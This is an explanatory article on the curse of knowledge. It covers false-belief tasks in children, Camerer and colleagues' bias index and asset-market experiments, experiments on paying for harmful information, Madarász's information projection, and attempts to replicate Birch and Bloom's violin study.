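# The curse of knowledge: how better-informed interpreters misread less-informed minds

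## What is the curse of knowledge?

The curse of knowledge is the tendency of someone who knows more to judge less-informed people as if they shared that knowledge. Psychologists demonstrate it with a story they act out for young children. Sally puts a ball in a box and leaves the room, and Anne hides the ball under a basket. When Sally comes back, the child has to say where she will look. Sally did not see the ball move, so she should look in the box. Three-year-olds, who know where the ball is, tend to say she will look under the basket. By the age of five, children tend to say the box. Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein (2016), in *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief*, point out that the younger children's errors lean toward what they themselves know, rather than being random.

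The story is a false-belief task, which tests whether someone can predict the behaviour of a person with a false belief about the world. Psychologists use such tasks to measure theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and use them to predict behaviour. The ball's new hiding place is privileged information because the child knows it and Sally does not. This makes the child a better-informed interpreter, meaning any person or computer system that attributes beliefs or preferences to someone while knowing relevant facts that person lacks.

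A child can fail a false-belief task for reasons other than the curse of knowledge, but the usual version of the task doesn't separate them. Ghrear and colleagues describe a variant that does. You know that Sally left her chocolates in the cupboard, and her mother then tells you that she is going to hide them somewhere. You can work out that Sally will be wrong about where the chocolates are without knowing where they are yourself, so you have no knowledge of their new location to set aside. Most classic tasks reveal the new location, so the child has to reason about a false belief and set aside their own knowledge at the same time. Researchers still argue about why three-year-olds fail. Some hold that children this young do not yet understand that a mind can misrepresent the world, while others point to memory, language or the difficulty of ignoring what one knows. Adults understand that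 beliefs can be false, but knowing where a missing object is can distort their predictions too, as Birch and Bloom found in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007).

### Forecasting someone else's forecast

The name comes from economics. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, credit it to Robin Hogarth, who studied judgment and decision-making. Models of trade between people with unequal information usually take it for granted that the better-informed side can work out what the other side thinks. On this assumption, the seller of a bad used car knows exactly how good the car looks to a buyer who is unaware of its faults. Camerer and colleagues argued that real sellers cannot fully put the faults out of their minds, and so may ask for less than the buyer would have paid. Extra information can cost its owner money, which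 is presumably why "curse" seemed the right word. (The buyer, of course, does rather well out of it.)

To state the bias exactly, they treated it as an error about forecasts. X is whatever people are trying to forecast, such as a company's earnings per share. X can also be an event that counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, in which case a forecast of X is a probability. The less-informed person has the information I0. The better-informed person has I1, which contains everything in I0 plus something more. E(X|I0), the expected value of X given I0, is the best forecast anyone could make from I0, and E(X|I1) is the best forecast from I1. If the additional information is the answer itself, E(X|I1) is the true value of X.

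The better-informed person now has to forecast the other person's forecast. In this notation that is E[E(X|I0)|I1], the expected value, given I1, of the forecast that someone would make from I0. A rule of probability theory called the law of iterated expectations fixes the right answer:

E[E(X|I0)|I1] = E(X|I0)

A better-informed forecaster should ignore the extra information when predicting a less-informed person's forecast. Someone who has the larger information set, I1, also has everything in the other person's set, I0, so they can work from I0 alone and reach the same forecast. The extra information would help only if the task were to forecast X itself.

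Conversely, someone who has only I0 can best predict a better-informed person's forecast by offering their own, since E[E(X|I1)|I0] also equals E(X|I0). If they expected the expert to forecast a higher number, they should already have raised their own. So using one's own forecast to predict another person's is a mistake only for the better-informed person.

This rests on two idealised assumptions. The first is that the less-informed person makes the best possible use of I0. Real people often do not, so in their market experiment Camerer and colleagues replaced E(X|I0) with the average forecast of an actual group of students. The second is that the better-informed person knows what I0 contains. Outside a laboratory, people often have to guess what someone else knows, and it can be reasonable to assume that the other person shares much of their knowledge.

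### The bias index

When the curse is at work, the guess lands somewhere between the uninformed forecast and the informed one. Camerer and colleagues proposed a simple model of this:

E[E(X|I0)|I1] = wE(X|I1) + (1 − w)E(X|I0)

The left side now stands for what the better-informed person actually guesses, and no longer for what probability theory says they ought to guess. The right side is a weighted average of the two forecasts. The weight w is the bias index. If w is 0, the person has followed the law of iterated expectations. If w is 1, they have treated everyone else as knowing all of I1. Rearranging the equation gives a way to calculate it:

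w = (guess − E(X|I0)) / (E(X|I1) − E(X|I0))

In an invented example, a group of people read a report on a company and forecast average earnings of 3.00 dollars per share. The true figure is 4.00. An analyst who has seen the true figure guesses that the group forecast 3.40. The index, w, is then (3.40 − 3.00) / (4.00 − 3.00) = 0.4, meaning that the analyst's guess has moved 40 percent of the way from the uninformed forecast to the truth. If the true figure had been 2.00, the same degree of bias would have lowered the guess to 0.4 × 2.00 + 0.6 × 3.00 = 2.60. A high w therefore means that the guess is pulled strongly toward what the interpreter knows, whether the news is good or bad.

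The index divides by the gap between the two forecasts, so it is unreliable when the gap is small. If the true figure in the example had been 3.05, a guess of 3.40 would give a w of 8, which mostly reflects ordinary sloppy guessing. Camerer and colleagues note that values below 0 or above 1 are possible but rare. The index also doesn't show why the analyst guessed wrong. The analyst may have forgotten that the group had not seen the results, or may have remembered and tried to correct for it, but not corrected enough. And an average of 0.4 across many analysts could mean that each of them went 40 percent of the way, or that four in ten went all the way and the rest did not move.

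Sally's case fits the same scheme. Let X be 1 if the ball is under the basket and 0 if it is not. Sally's forecast is close to 0 and the child's is 1. A child who answers "basket" scores a w of about 1, a child who answers "box" scores about 0, and the task allows no score in between. This is a limitation if the bias comes in degrees, and it is one reason Ghrear and colleagues call for continuous measures instead of pass-or-fail ones. Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff designed a continuous task that measures how far knowing an object's actual location biases people's estimates of where a misinformed person will search.

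### Related biases

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to overestimate how predictable it was. Camerer and colleagues treat it as the curse of knowledge applied to one's earlier, less-informed self. Many psychologists use the two names interchangeably, and the experiments overlap. In a 1975 study by Baruch Fischhoff, which Ghrear and colleagues describe, participants read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas, and some of them also learned that it had ended in a stalemate. Those who knew the outcome thought it more likely that an uninformed peer would predict a stalemate. This is hindsight bias because it concerns an outcome, and it is also the curse of knowledge because it concerns another person. The curse of knowledge is broader in one respect, because the privileged information can be any fact, such as the meaning of a technical term.

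The false consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how common one's own choices and opinions are (Ross, Greene and House, *The "False Consensus Effect"*, 1977). It requires only a preference, not extra knowledge. The illusion of transparency is the tendency to overestimate how well others can read one's thoughts and feelings. In this case, the privileged information is about oneself.

The curse of knowledge appears to be narrower than egocentrism, the habit of assuming that others see things as we do. In *Children Are Cursed*, Birch and Bloom (2003) tested the difference with children aged three to five and a puppet named Percy. The children saw sets of toys with something hidden inside, and learned that Percy had looked inside one set but not the other. The children had looked inside both sets themselves on half of the trials, and inside neither on the other half. An egocentric child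 should overestimate Percy's knowledge when the child knows what is inside, and underestimate it when the child does not. The children made only the first mistake, and judged Percy's knowledge more accurately when they did not know what was inside.

### Why it matters for interpretation

To interpret someone is to work out what they believe and want from what they say and do, and a mistake about either usually leads to a mistake about the other. The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that we explain an action by pairing a belief with a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of a man who flips a switch because he wants light and believes the switch will turn it on, unaware that he is also alerting a prowler outside. An interpreter who knows about the prowler and assumes the man does too may see the action as a warning, and so credit the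 man with a desire he never had. Sally's search can be misread in the same way. If she goes to the box, someone who thinks she knows the ball is in the basket will conclude that she doesn't want it.

Similar misreadings affect blame and conversation. Camerer and colleagues expect employers to judge sound decisions too harshly when they end badly, because employers who know the result will think it was more foreseeable than it was. *Lifting the curse of knowing* (Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which some participants received privileged information suggesting that a speaker was being sarcastic. These participants were more likely to think that the person receiving the message would also take it as sarcasm.

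However, interpreters cannot simply stop using their own beliefs. Davidson saw that we cannot tell what a stranger's words mean without knowing what the stranger believes, and that we cannot find out what the stranger believes without knowing what the words mean. His solution was interpretive charity, the rule of interpreting others so that most of their beliefs are true or reasonable by the interpreter's own standards. If a stranger keeps making a certain sound when a rabbit is nearby, we start by guessing that the sound has to do with rabbits, which assumes that the stranger has noticed the rabbit too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Davidson thought the general rule indispensable, but that any particular belief we attribute this way remains open to revision.

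Charity of this sort resembles the curse of knowledge because the interpreter starts by assuming that the other person sees the world as the interpreter does. That assumption fails for facts the other person had no way of knowing. Siantonas (2023) retells a case from the philosopher Richard Grandy. Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini, and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man is not a philosopher, but there is a philosopher drinking a martini in the garden, where Paul cannot see him. An interpreter who wanted above all to make Paul's sentence true would take him to be talking about the man in the garden, which is surely wrong, since Paul has no idea that the man is there. Davidson left room for "intelligible error" of this kind. Grandy went further and proposed a different rule, the principle of humanity, under which we interpret others by asking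 what we would believe and say in their place. In Paul's place, we might well mistake a stranger for a philosopher, but we would not be talking about a man we didn't know was there.

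## Do money, feedback and markets remove the bias?

Interpreters who follow Grandy's rule set aside whatever the other person had no way of knowing. Economists could reasonably suspect that people would manage this if they were paid to. The early evidence for the curse came from psychology experiments in which participants earned nothing for accurate answers and never found out how wrong they had been. There was also no market in which people with better judgment could profit from their mistakes. Camerer and colleagues designed their experiment to include payment for accuracy, feedback and a market.

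### Trading on other people's forecasts

In the first stage, 51 business students at the Wharton School read short reports on eight real but little-known companies. The reports came from Value Line, a research service for investors, and dated from the start of 1980. Each gave the company's annual earnings per share from 1970 to 1979, some quarterly figures and a few paragraphs on its prospects. The students filled in a blank box with their forecast of the 1980 earnings per share, and earned a dollar for each forecast within 10 percent of the true figure.

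Two months later, two groups of nine students received the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. For each company, they traded an asset that paid a single dividend equal to the first group's average forecast. They knew this rule but not the average. Each trader started with two assets and 50 dollars of borrowed money, and buyers and sellers called out prices. Traders could sell assets they did not own if they paid the dividends on them, so anyone who thought a price was too high could keep selling and push it down. Traders wrote down their guesses of the first group's average before, between and after the two short trading periods for each company, and earned 25 cents for each guess within 10 percent.

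Each asset paid the first group's average forecast of a company's earnings, regardless of what the company actually earned. Suppose the average forecast was 3.40 dollars and the company earned 3.66. A trader who paid 3.55 because of the higher actual earnings would lose 15 cents. Camerer and colleagues compare the traders to investment bankers, who know more about a company than the public does but have to price its shares by what the public will think.

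But knowing the result changes how people read a report. Diamond Shamrock, an oil, gas and chemicals company, earned 3.37 dollars per share in 1979 and 3.66 in 1980. Value Line's analysts mentioned that buying a coal company had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents, and that the effect should be smaller in 1980. To a trader who knows the 3.66, the 30 cents seems like the most important detail in the report, because adding it to 3.37 gives 3.67. It is then easy to assume that the first group did the same sum. But the analysts also expected chemical sales to fall, worried about a recession, and pointed out that the company's wells did not produce enough crude oil for its refinery. The first group had to predict the 1980 figure without seeing it, and had no special reason to pick out the 30 cents. Camerer and colleagues point out that it stands out only because it explains the actual result.

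To separate the effect of trading from those of money and feedback, they also had business students at the University of Chicago guess the first group's average without a market.

| Group | Knew the actual earnings | Learned the right answer afterwards | Traded | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wharton traders | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18 |
| Chicago, incentives only | Yes | No | No | 19 |
| Chicago, incentives and feedback | Yes | Yes | No | 13 |
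| Chicago controls | No | No | No | 17 |
| Chicago controls with feedback | No | Yes | No | 14 |

The controls' guesses scattered randomly around the first group's average. Chicago students could therefore predict Wharton students well, as long as they did not know how the companies had done.

### How much did the market help?

Prices settled between the first group's average forecast and the actual earnings. Statistical tests ruled out both an unbiased market and one in which traders behaved as if everybody knew the results. Caution about spending money cannot explain the bias, because the actual earnings were above the forecast for some companies and below it for others. Madarász (2012), in *Information Projection*, puts the bias at 30 percent of the distance from the forecast to the actual earnings for prices, and 60 percent for individual judgments.

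Money alone did not remove the bias, since the Chicago students earned a dollar for each accurate guess and were still biased. Feedback did not noticeably help either. In the comparisons Camerer and colleagues report, the students with feedback did better on four companies and worse on three. The groups had only 13 and 19 people, so a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. The feedback was also hard to learn from. A student who knew that a company had done well would tend to guess too high, and one who knew it had done badly would tend to guess too low. Learning that the last guess was 20 cents too high therefore doesn't help with the next company unless the student notices that the errors always lean toward the actual earnings.

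Trading seemed to reduce the bias more. After the second trading period, the traders' guesses showed about half as much bias as those of the Chicago students. There were also signs of improvement within the markets. The bias in prices shrank from the first period to the second in 11 of 13 comparisons. However, only four of these reductions were significant, at a lenient 10 percent level, and both increases were significant too. Of the 131 clear shifts in traders' guesses, 83 were away from the actual earnings and 48 were toward them.

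Camerer and colleagues suggest that less biased traders acted more often, and that the others learned from their bids and offers. They ranked the nine traders in each market from −4 (most biased) to +4 (least biased), using guesses made before trading began. If bias were unrelated to activity, the average rank of the person making a bid, an offer or an acceptance would have been 0. It was 0.30, and 0.43 for the first five actions in a period. When the middle-ranked traders are excluded, the less biased half took 55.8 percent of the actions. The researchers call this effect small, and its statistical significance is probably overstated, because their test treats every action as independent even though the same 18 people took all of them.

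The explanation also requires less biased traders to know that they are less biased, since otherwise everyone would trade with equal confidence. When asked afterwards to predict their rank in trading profits and in accuracy, traders did fairly well, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.99, but by then they had seen their results. Traders also could not reliably infer from their profits that they were less biased, because the correlation between the profit and accuracy rankings was 0.39 in one market and about zero in the other.

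The evidence that markets halve the bias is thin. The difference between traders and Chicago students was significant for only three of the eight companies, and for one of those only on a one-sided test. For two companies, including Diamond Shamrock, the traders were slightly more biased. Nine people who hear one another's bids are not independent observations, so in a sense there were only two observations of a market. The traders also attended a different university from the Chicago students and had experience of earlier market experiments. The controls only partly address the difference in universities. They show that Chicago students were unbiased when they had nothing to ignore, but not whether they were as good as Wharton students at ignoring something.

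Small market experiments have a poor replication record. *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?* (Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2025) retested 17 claims from four well-known studies, using 166 new markets and 1,544 participants. Of the 14 results originally reported as significant, 3 replicated, and the new effects averaged 2.9 percent of the original size. The failures included findings about emotions, self-control and gender differences in price bubbles, so they do not bear directly on the curse of knowledge, but they are a good reason to treat the "about half" estimate as a rough guess. There is much better evidence that the bias persists when participants are paid, because it appeared in both markets and in both groups of informed Chicago students, and was absent in the controls.

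### The seller who asks too little

Camerer and colleagues argue that any bias that markets leave in place can be good for the market as a whole. They start from a problem that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the used cars on sale are good and worth 10,000 dollars to a buyer, and half are bad and worth 4,000. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they will pay at most the average, 7,000. Owners of good cars want at least 8,000, so they don't sell. Buyers then realise that only bad cars are left, and the price drops to 4,000. No good cars are sold, even though a sale at 9,000 would have benefited both buyer and seller.

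If every seller has a bias index of 0.5, each guesses that buyers know about half of what the seller knows. The owner of a bad car expects buyers to value it at 5,500, halfway between 4,000 and 7,000, and asks for that. The owner of a good car expects 8,500 and asks for that. Asking prices now rise with quality, so a buyer who notices this can safely pay 8,500 for a good car, and the sale that Akerlof's problem prevented goes ahead. Camerer and colleagues write that "individual irrationality can enhance collective rationality." The same buyer will refuse to pay 5,500 for a bad car, so its owner will have to lower the price.

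The benefit is fragile because buyers have to learn that prices track quality, and once they have, an owner of a bad car who is free of the curse can ask 8,500 and get it. The more buyers trust prices, the more such an owner can gain. So the curse helps buyers only while enough sellers have it, and those sellers lose money to the ones without it.

Some evidence suggests that people give away an advantage this way. Camerer and colleagues cite bargaining experiments by Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher in which only one side knew how much money there was to divide. The informed side offered more when there was more to divide, although it would have made full use of its knowledge by offering the same sum whatever the amount. A sense of fairness would also lead people to offer more, so this result is weaker evidence for the curse than the asset market results.

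### Paying for information that does harm

The traders in 1989 could not choose whether to see the actual earnings. In ordinary life people usually decide what to find out, and someone who knew about the curse could choose not to look. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, tested whether people do this.

In their first experiment, 14 students tried to solve a puzzle that required insight. They earned $6 minus a cent for every second they took, up to ten minutes. Another 99 students, 50 of whom knew the solution, predicted how long one of these solvers would need. Predictors earned a cent for every second they guessed, but nothing if the guess was longer than the solver's actual time. The researchers had in mind an inventor who wants to improve a product for as long as possible but must launch it before a rival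 does. A further 53 students, the choosers, decided whether to be paid the same as an informed predictor or an uninformed one.

The solvers spent 422 seconds on average, including the eight who gave no solution within the ten minutes. Uninformed predictors guessed 281 seconds and informed ones 216, so both groups thought the puzzle was much easier than it was, especially those who knew the answer. Informed predictors earned $1.46 on average, against $1.77 for uninformed ones. The choosers expected informed predictors to earn more ($3.43 against $2.77), and 33 of the 53 choosers tied their pay to an informed predictor.

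The gap between the guesses is well supported, but the other results are less certain. Neither the difference in predictors' earnings nor the majority of choosers favoring informed predictors was significant at the usual 5 percent level. Choosers who picked an informed predictor earned much less than the others, $1.51 against $2.63, but much of that difference depended on how people happened to be paired. When the researchers simulated 1,000 other pairings, choosers who picked an uninformed predictor earned more in 744 of them.

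The second experiment put a price on the information. Sixty-six business students watched short clips in which two nearly identical pictures alternated with a white flash between them. In one clip, a helicopter's shadow came and went. The changes are hard to spot but obvious once you know about them. The students guessed what share of their uninformed classmates would notice, and earned up to 10 dollars for a close guess. The true figure was 20 percent. Students who did not know what changed guessed 30 percent on average, but the same students guessed 58 percent for a clip where they had been told.

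For one clip, each student received an envelope with the answer inside and could open it only by giving up a 50-cent bonus. Nineteen of the 66 opened it. They guessed 55 percent on average, and none earned anything for their guess. The 47 who left it sealed guessed 35 percent on average and earned an average of 1.49 dollars. Curiosity probably doesn't explain why students opened the envelope, since the researchers had promised to reveal all the answers at the end. The fee may have misled some students, however, because people tend to assume that something with a price is worth having.

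How the students learned the answer made little difference to the bias. Thirteen students in the uninformed condition spotted a change on their own, so they knew firsthand what it took to find it. They guessed that 63 percent of their classmates would do the same. Those who failed to spot it guessed 22 percent, which was almost exactly right.

People can learn to avoid such information. In the third experiment, 59 students chose over six rounds whether to receive the earnings of an informed or an uninformed guesser from the second experiment. Choosing the informed guesser cost 10 cents. The share who paid rose from 22 percent in the first round to 37 percent in the second. From the third round on, the students also learned how many people had really noticed the change, and by the sixth round the share had fallen to 19 percent. Loewenstein and colleagues also describe a small follow-up to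 the 1989 markets, in which Camerer auctioned the actual earnings to 18 participants. At first, most offered money for the information. After four rounds hardly anyone did, and a few wanted to be paid to take it.

This result may differ from the failure of feedback in 1989 because the tasks differed. The Chicago students had to correct their own guesses while knowing the answer. The students in the third experiment never learned what had changed in the pictures, and only had to notice that informed guessers earned less. It may well be easier for people to learn that some knowledge lowers their earnings than to stop using it once they have it. These findings also have limits. Knowing the answer to a trivia question can improve predictions, because a surprising answer suggests that few people will get it right, whereas the solution to an insight puzzle tends to feel obvious as soon as one sees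 it.

### From misjudged knowledge to misjudged character

So far the mistake has been about what other people think. Madarász showed how it can spread to judgments of what they are like. In his model of information projection, people exaggerate the chance that others have seen the information that they themselves have seen. If the true chance is p, a biased person takes it to be

(1 − ρ)p + ρ

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the degree of projection, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. If there is a 20 percent chance that a colleague has read a certain email and ρ is 0.5, someone who has read it will put the chance at 60 percent.

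This resembles the bias index w, and in the 1989 experiment the two give the same average guess. Their predictions differ when the other person also has private information. Suppose a doctor has seen only a patient's scan, and a colleague has seen only the patient's medical history. A doctor with a w of 1 expects the colleague to reach the doctor's own conclusion. A doctor with a ρ of 1 assumes that the colleague has seen both, and so expects the colleague to do better than the doctor could. Madarász's main point is that people who project their information overestimate how well others can choose, and are then too surprised when things go wrong.

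He illustrates it with a dinner party. Alex is cooking either fish or meat for Tanya. He is equally likely to be kind and want to serve her favourite, or selfish and serve his own. Alex has only a hint about her taste, which is right two times out of three. A kind Alex serves the right dish two-thirds of the time, and a selfish one does so half the time, by luck. If Tanya reasons correctly, the right dish raises her estimate that he is kind from 1/2 to 4/7, and the wrong dish lowers it to 2/5. If she projects completely, she thinks he knows exactly what she likes. The right dish then raises her estimate to 2/3, and the wrong dish lowers it to 0, because a kind man who knew her taste would never have served it.

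These errors do not cancel out. Tanya gets the right dish 7 times in 12, so her estimate of Alex's kindness averages 7/12 × 2/3, or about 39 percent, when it should average 50 percent. She makes the same kind of mistake as the interpreter who takes an unwitting flick of a light switch for a warning.

Madarász applies the same reasoning to experts. Suppose a radiologist misses a small tumour on an X-ray. An evaluator who has since learned where the tumour is finds it easily, and so underestimates the radiologist's competence. To protect themselves, radiologists who expect this will order too many tests that tell them early what the evaluator will learn later, such as an extra scan of a broken bone. They will also avoid tests whose ambiguous results would look clear in hindsight, such as mammograms, even though a mammogram may be the best way to catch a cancer early. Closer monitoring makes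 both problems worse, since it gives the evaluator more information to wrongly assume the radiologist had.

Madarász points to findings by Studdert and colleagues that most physicians practise defensively in both directions. This fits the model, but doctors could have reason to fear lawsuits even if no judge or juror had hindsight bias. A laboratory experiment can isolate the mechanism better. In *Never underestimate your opponent*, Danz (2020) showed people how some of their competitors had performed, and varied whether they also had information that was only available afterwards. The participants then chose between a fixed rate for each piece of work and a tournament. Danz found that hindsight bias led people to overrate themselves relative to others and to enter the tournament too often.

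Camerer and colleagues had expected the curse to have the opposite effect on firms. A firm that has spotted an opportunity may assume its rivals have spotted it too, and so overestimate the competition. Both predictions can be right. People who project their knowledge onto rivals will expect strong competition if they have not yet seen the rivals' results. If they have seen the rivals do badly, they will put it down to a lack of ability, as the evaluator does with the radiologist.

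### Do people expect the bias in others?

The radiologist's defensive tests make sense only if he anticipates the evaluator's bias. In *The Biases of Others*, Madarász, Danz and Wang (2018) tested whether people anticipate such bias, using experiments where a better-informed principal (in effect, an employer) judged a less-informed agent. An earlier version, *Biases of Others* (Madarász, Danz and Wang, 2014), describes two measures of the agents' expectations. The researchers asked agents to estimate the principals' estimates and let them choose how they would be paid. Principals exaggerated how far agents should act as if they had the extra information, and agents anticipated this on both measures.

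However, they anticipated too little of it. The researchers were testing Madarász's theory of projection equilibrium, which links the two mistakes. Under the theory, someone who projects to degree ρ expects others to project onto them only to degree ρ². Since ρ is a fraction, ρ² is smaller, so a person with a ρ of 0.5 acts as if other people's ρ were 0.25. The theory's explanation is that agents project too. They partly assume that the principal knows what they know, including how little information they had, so they underestimate the principal's mistake. Madarász and colleagues found that the two degrees of bias were distributed across participants much as the theory predicts. Madarász devised the theory and helped to test it, so confirmation by another team would be useful.

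If people only partly expect the bias, they will not fully protect themselves against it. Madarász's *Projective Thinking*, the most recent version of the theory, applies this to the courts, where judges find people liable too readily and those at risk of being found liable don't expect this enough. *Projection Equilibrium*, also by Madarász, considers people who would all gain by investing in a joint project but are unsure of one another's preferences. Each person assumes the others know that he or she is willing, mistakes their hesitation for hostility, and holds back too. In trade, the theory implies that better-informed people bluff too little because they feel the other side can partly see through them. Madarász reports that the theory's predictions about trade match the experimental evidence.

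## Do adults let their own knowledge distort their reading of a false belief?

The students in the market experiments had to guess how other people would interpret a company report, which is hard even without extra knowledge to ignore. A false-belief story is much easier because it states what the other person saw and missed. Adults almost always predict correctly where Sally will search, which may be why most false-belief studies involve children and most hindsight studies involve adults, a difference noted in *Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning* (2021). In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, Birch and Bloom gave adults a version of Sally's story with a more sensitive measure of their answers.

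### Vicki's violin

Vicki finishes playing her violin, puts it in a blue container and goes outside. The room also has a red, a green and a purple container. While she is out, her sister Denise moves the violin and then rearranges the containers, so that the red one stands where the blue one was. Participants see pictures of the room before and after, and estimate the percent chance that Vicki will first look in each container.

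The blue container is the obvious answer, because Vicki left her violin there and doesn't know that anyone has moved it. The red container is also a reasonable answer, because it now stands where the blue one was, and she might walk to that spot out of habit.

Birch and Bloom gave 155 students one of three versions of the story. In the ignorance version, Denise moves the violin to "another container". In the knowledge-plausible version she moves it to the red container, and in the knowledge-implausible version to the purple one, which does not stand in the old spot. Vicki knows exactly the same in all three, so participants should make the same prediction each time. Abutto (2023), in *Replication of study 'The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs'*, lists the average ratings:

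| Version | Violin's new place | Blue | Red | Purple | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not stated | 71% | 23% | 2% | 3% |
| Knowledge-plausible | Red | 59% | 34% | 3% | 4% |
| Knowledge-implausible | Purple | 73% | 19% | 6% | 3% |

Students who knew that the violin was in the red container thought Vicki more likely to look there and less likely to look in the blue one. A question that allowed only one answer would not show this shift, because someone who puts the chance of blue at 59 percent will still answer "blue". The shift is fairly modest on the bias index. A participant who treated Vicki as fully informed would put red at 100 percent, so a rise from 23 to 34 percent gives a w of 11/77, or about 0.14.

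Birch and Bloom concluded that knowledge distorts adults' reasoning about beliefs when it fits a plausible story. On their account, the red container's position suggests a reason why Vicki might look there, and participants who know that the violin is inside give that reason too much weight. The purple container's position suggests no such reason, and participants who knew that the violin was there did not rate it significantly higher. However, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) point out in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* that purple ratings were so close to zero that a real difference could have been hard to detect.

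### Seven larger experiments

Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt hoped to use the violin task to measure how well individual adults reason about other minds. They ended up running seven experiments with 3,074 students and online workers. Some used new pictures, and four used the originals.

They compared their results with the original ones using Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. In the original study, knowing that the violin was in the red container raised the red rating by 11 points. The standard deviation was about 23.5 points, so d was 0.47. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of this size means that a randomly chosen person from the informed group will give a higher rating than one from the ignorant group about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

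The average ratings of the red container were as follows:

| Experiment | Participants | Ignorance | Knowledge-implausible | Knowledge-plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 155 | 23% | 19% | 34% |
| 1 | 460 | 23% | 20% | 23% |
| 2 | 527 | 22% | 31% | 33% |
| 3 | 319 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| 4 | 304 | 22% | 17% | 24% |
| 5 | 305 | 21% | 22% | 27% |
| 6 | 242 | 28% | 22% | 31% |
| 7 | 917 | 17% | 16% | 22% |

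(The total for Experiment 2 includes a fourth group of 134.)

The knowledge effect, the gap between the knowledge-plausible and ignorance groups, was significant in Experiments 2 and 7 and narrowly missed significance in Experiment 5. Across all seven experiments, its d was 0.20, which lowers the 63 percent to about 56 percent. In raw ratings, the gap was about 5 points instead of 11. The plausibility effect, the gap between the two groups that knew where the violin was, fell from a d of 0.65 to 0.24.

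Whether this counts as a successful replication depends on the standard. Both combined effects are in the original direction and are very unlikely to be due to chance. But Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt use a test proposed by the psychologist Uri Simonsohn, which requires the original study to have had at least a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as small as the new one. With about 50 people per group, it had a 17 percent chance of detecting the new knowledge effect and a 22 percent chance of detecting the new plausibility effect, so they call the result a failure to replicate. This seems fair, since the original study was too small to establish an effect of this size, but it doesn't mean that there is no effect. A new study would need 394 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of finding it.

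In Experiment 2, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container rated the red one at 31 percent, well above the 22 percent in the ignorance group. If they were projecting their own knowledge onto Vicki, they should have favoured purple. A fourth group, who read only that Denise had rearranged the containers and nothing about the violin, rated red at 29 percent. It is therefore hard to attribute the 33 percent in the knowledge-plausible group to knowing that the violin was in the red container. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt suggest that keeping two conflicting versions of events in mind may interfere with people's answers, or that a second perspective may change how closely they attend to Vicki's.

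However, the pattern in Experiment 2 did not recur reliably. In Experiment 6, people who knew about the purple container gave red a lower rating than the ignorance group did, and across all seven experiments these two groups hardly differed. The combined ratings of the red container seem to show the original pattern only weakly.

The ratings for the blue container are a bigger problem for the egocentric explanation. If people partly forget that Vicki is misinformed, they should be less sure that she will look in the blue container, where she left the violin. The blue rating fell by 12 points in the original study, but it did not fall significantly in the combined data from the seven experiments. The four ratings have to add up to 100, so some of red's extra points may have come from green and purple. Participants who don't know where the violin is may spread their guesses more widely. Only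 the knowledge-plausible story mentions the red container by name, and that alone could add a few points to red's rating.

### Other attempts to repeat the result

The replication atlas kept by FORRT, a group that promotes open research, lists only one attempt to replicate the violin study. That attempt failed, and it came from a collection of Stanford student projects that Boyce and colleagues published in 2023. The atlas is incomplete, since it omits Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt's seven experiments and several successful replications.

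Abutto, also at Stanford, ran the task online with 374 people, nearly all of them college students. The red rating was 20 percent in the ignorance group and 24 percent in the knowledge-plausible group, not a significant difference. The averages imply a d of about 0.19, almost exactly Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt's estimate. (Abutto reports 0.09, but that figure comes from a comparison that also includes the knowledge-implausible group.) So the result was not significant mainly because the study was too small to detect an effect that small. But the blue rating was slightly higher in the knowledge-plausible group than in the ignorance group, 66 percent against 60, the opposite of what the curse of knowledge predicts.

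Abutto also combined the original study with the new one and two earlier student replications, by Bridgers and Borchers, neither of which had found a significant effect. The red rating rose by an average of 4.9 points. But the original result should not count as evidence of its own replication, and without it the average is about 3.9 points, barely distinguishable from zero. This figure is rough because Abutto had to reconstruct Bridgers's result from incomplete information, with ChatGPT's help.

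Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, found a larger effect. They suspected that people project their knowledge mainly onto those who resemble them, and that many of Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt's ethnically mixed participants had seen Vicki as an outsider. Consistent with this, German participants in an earlier experiment by Todd and colleagues were biased about a German girl called Vicki but not about a Turkish girl called Yesim.

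Farrar and Ostojić replaced the violin with a ball and the coloured containers with differently shaped ones. The ball's owner was a white Western European like the participants, a West African, or a dog. In their first experiment, with 283 people, knowing where the ball was raised the rating of that container from 27 to 39 percent. The bias was at least as large for the dog as for the humans, but participants might have thought the dog could smell the ball. In the next two experiments, the characters were therefore outside and had to tap or scratch the window in front of a container. The bias appeared only for the Western European owner in the experiment with 281 participants, but appeared to a similar degree for all three owners in the one with 744.

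Across the three experiments, the effect size d was 0.39, about twice Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt's figure. Adjusting for the uneven spread of the ratings lowered it to 0.31. Differences between the owners had no reliable effect, so social distance probably doesn't explain why the two teams got different results. Farrar and Ostojić list four other studies that found the bias with the violin task. But O'Connor, Lucas and Riggs report in *Rethinking Egocentric Bias* (2023) that Samuel failed to replicate it in several large experiments that year.

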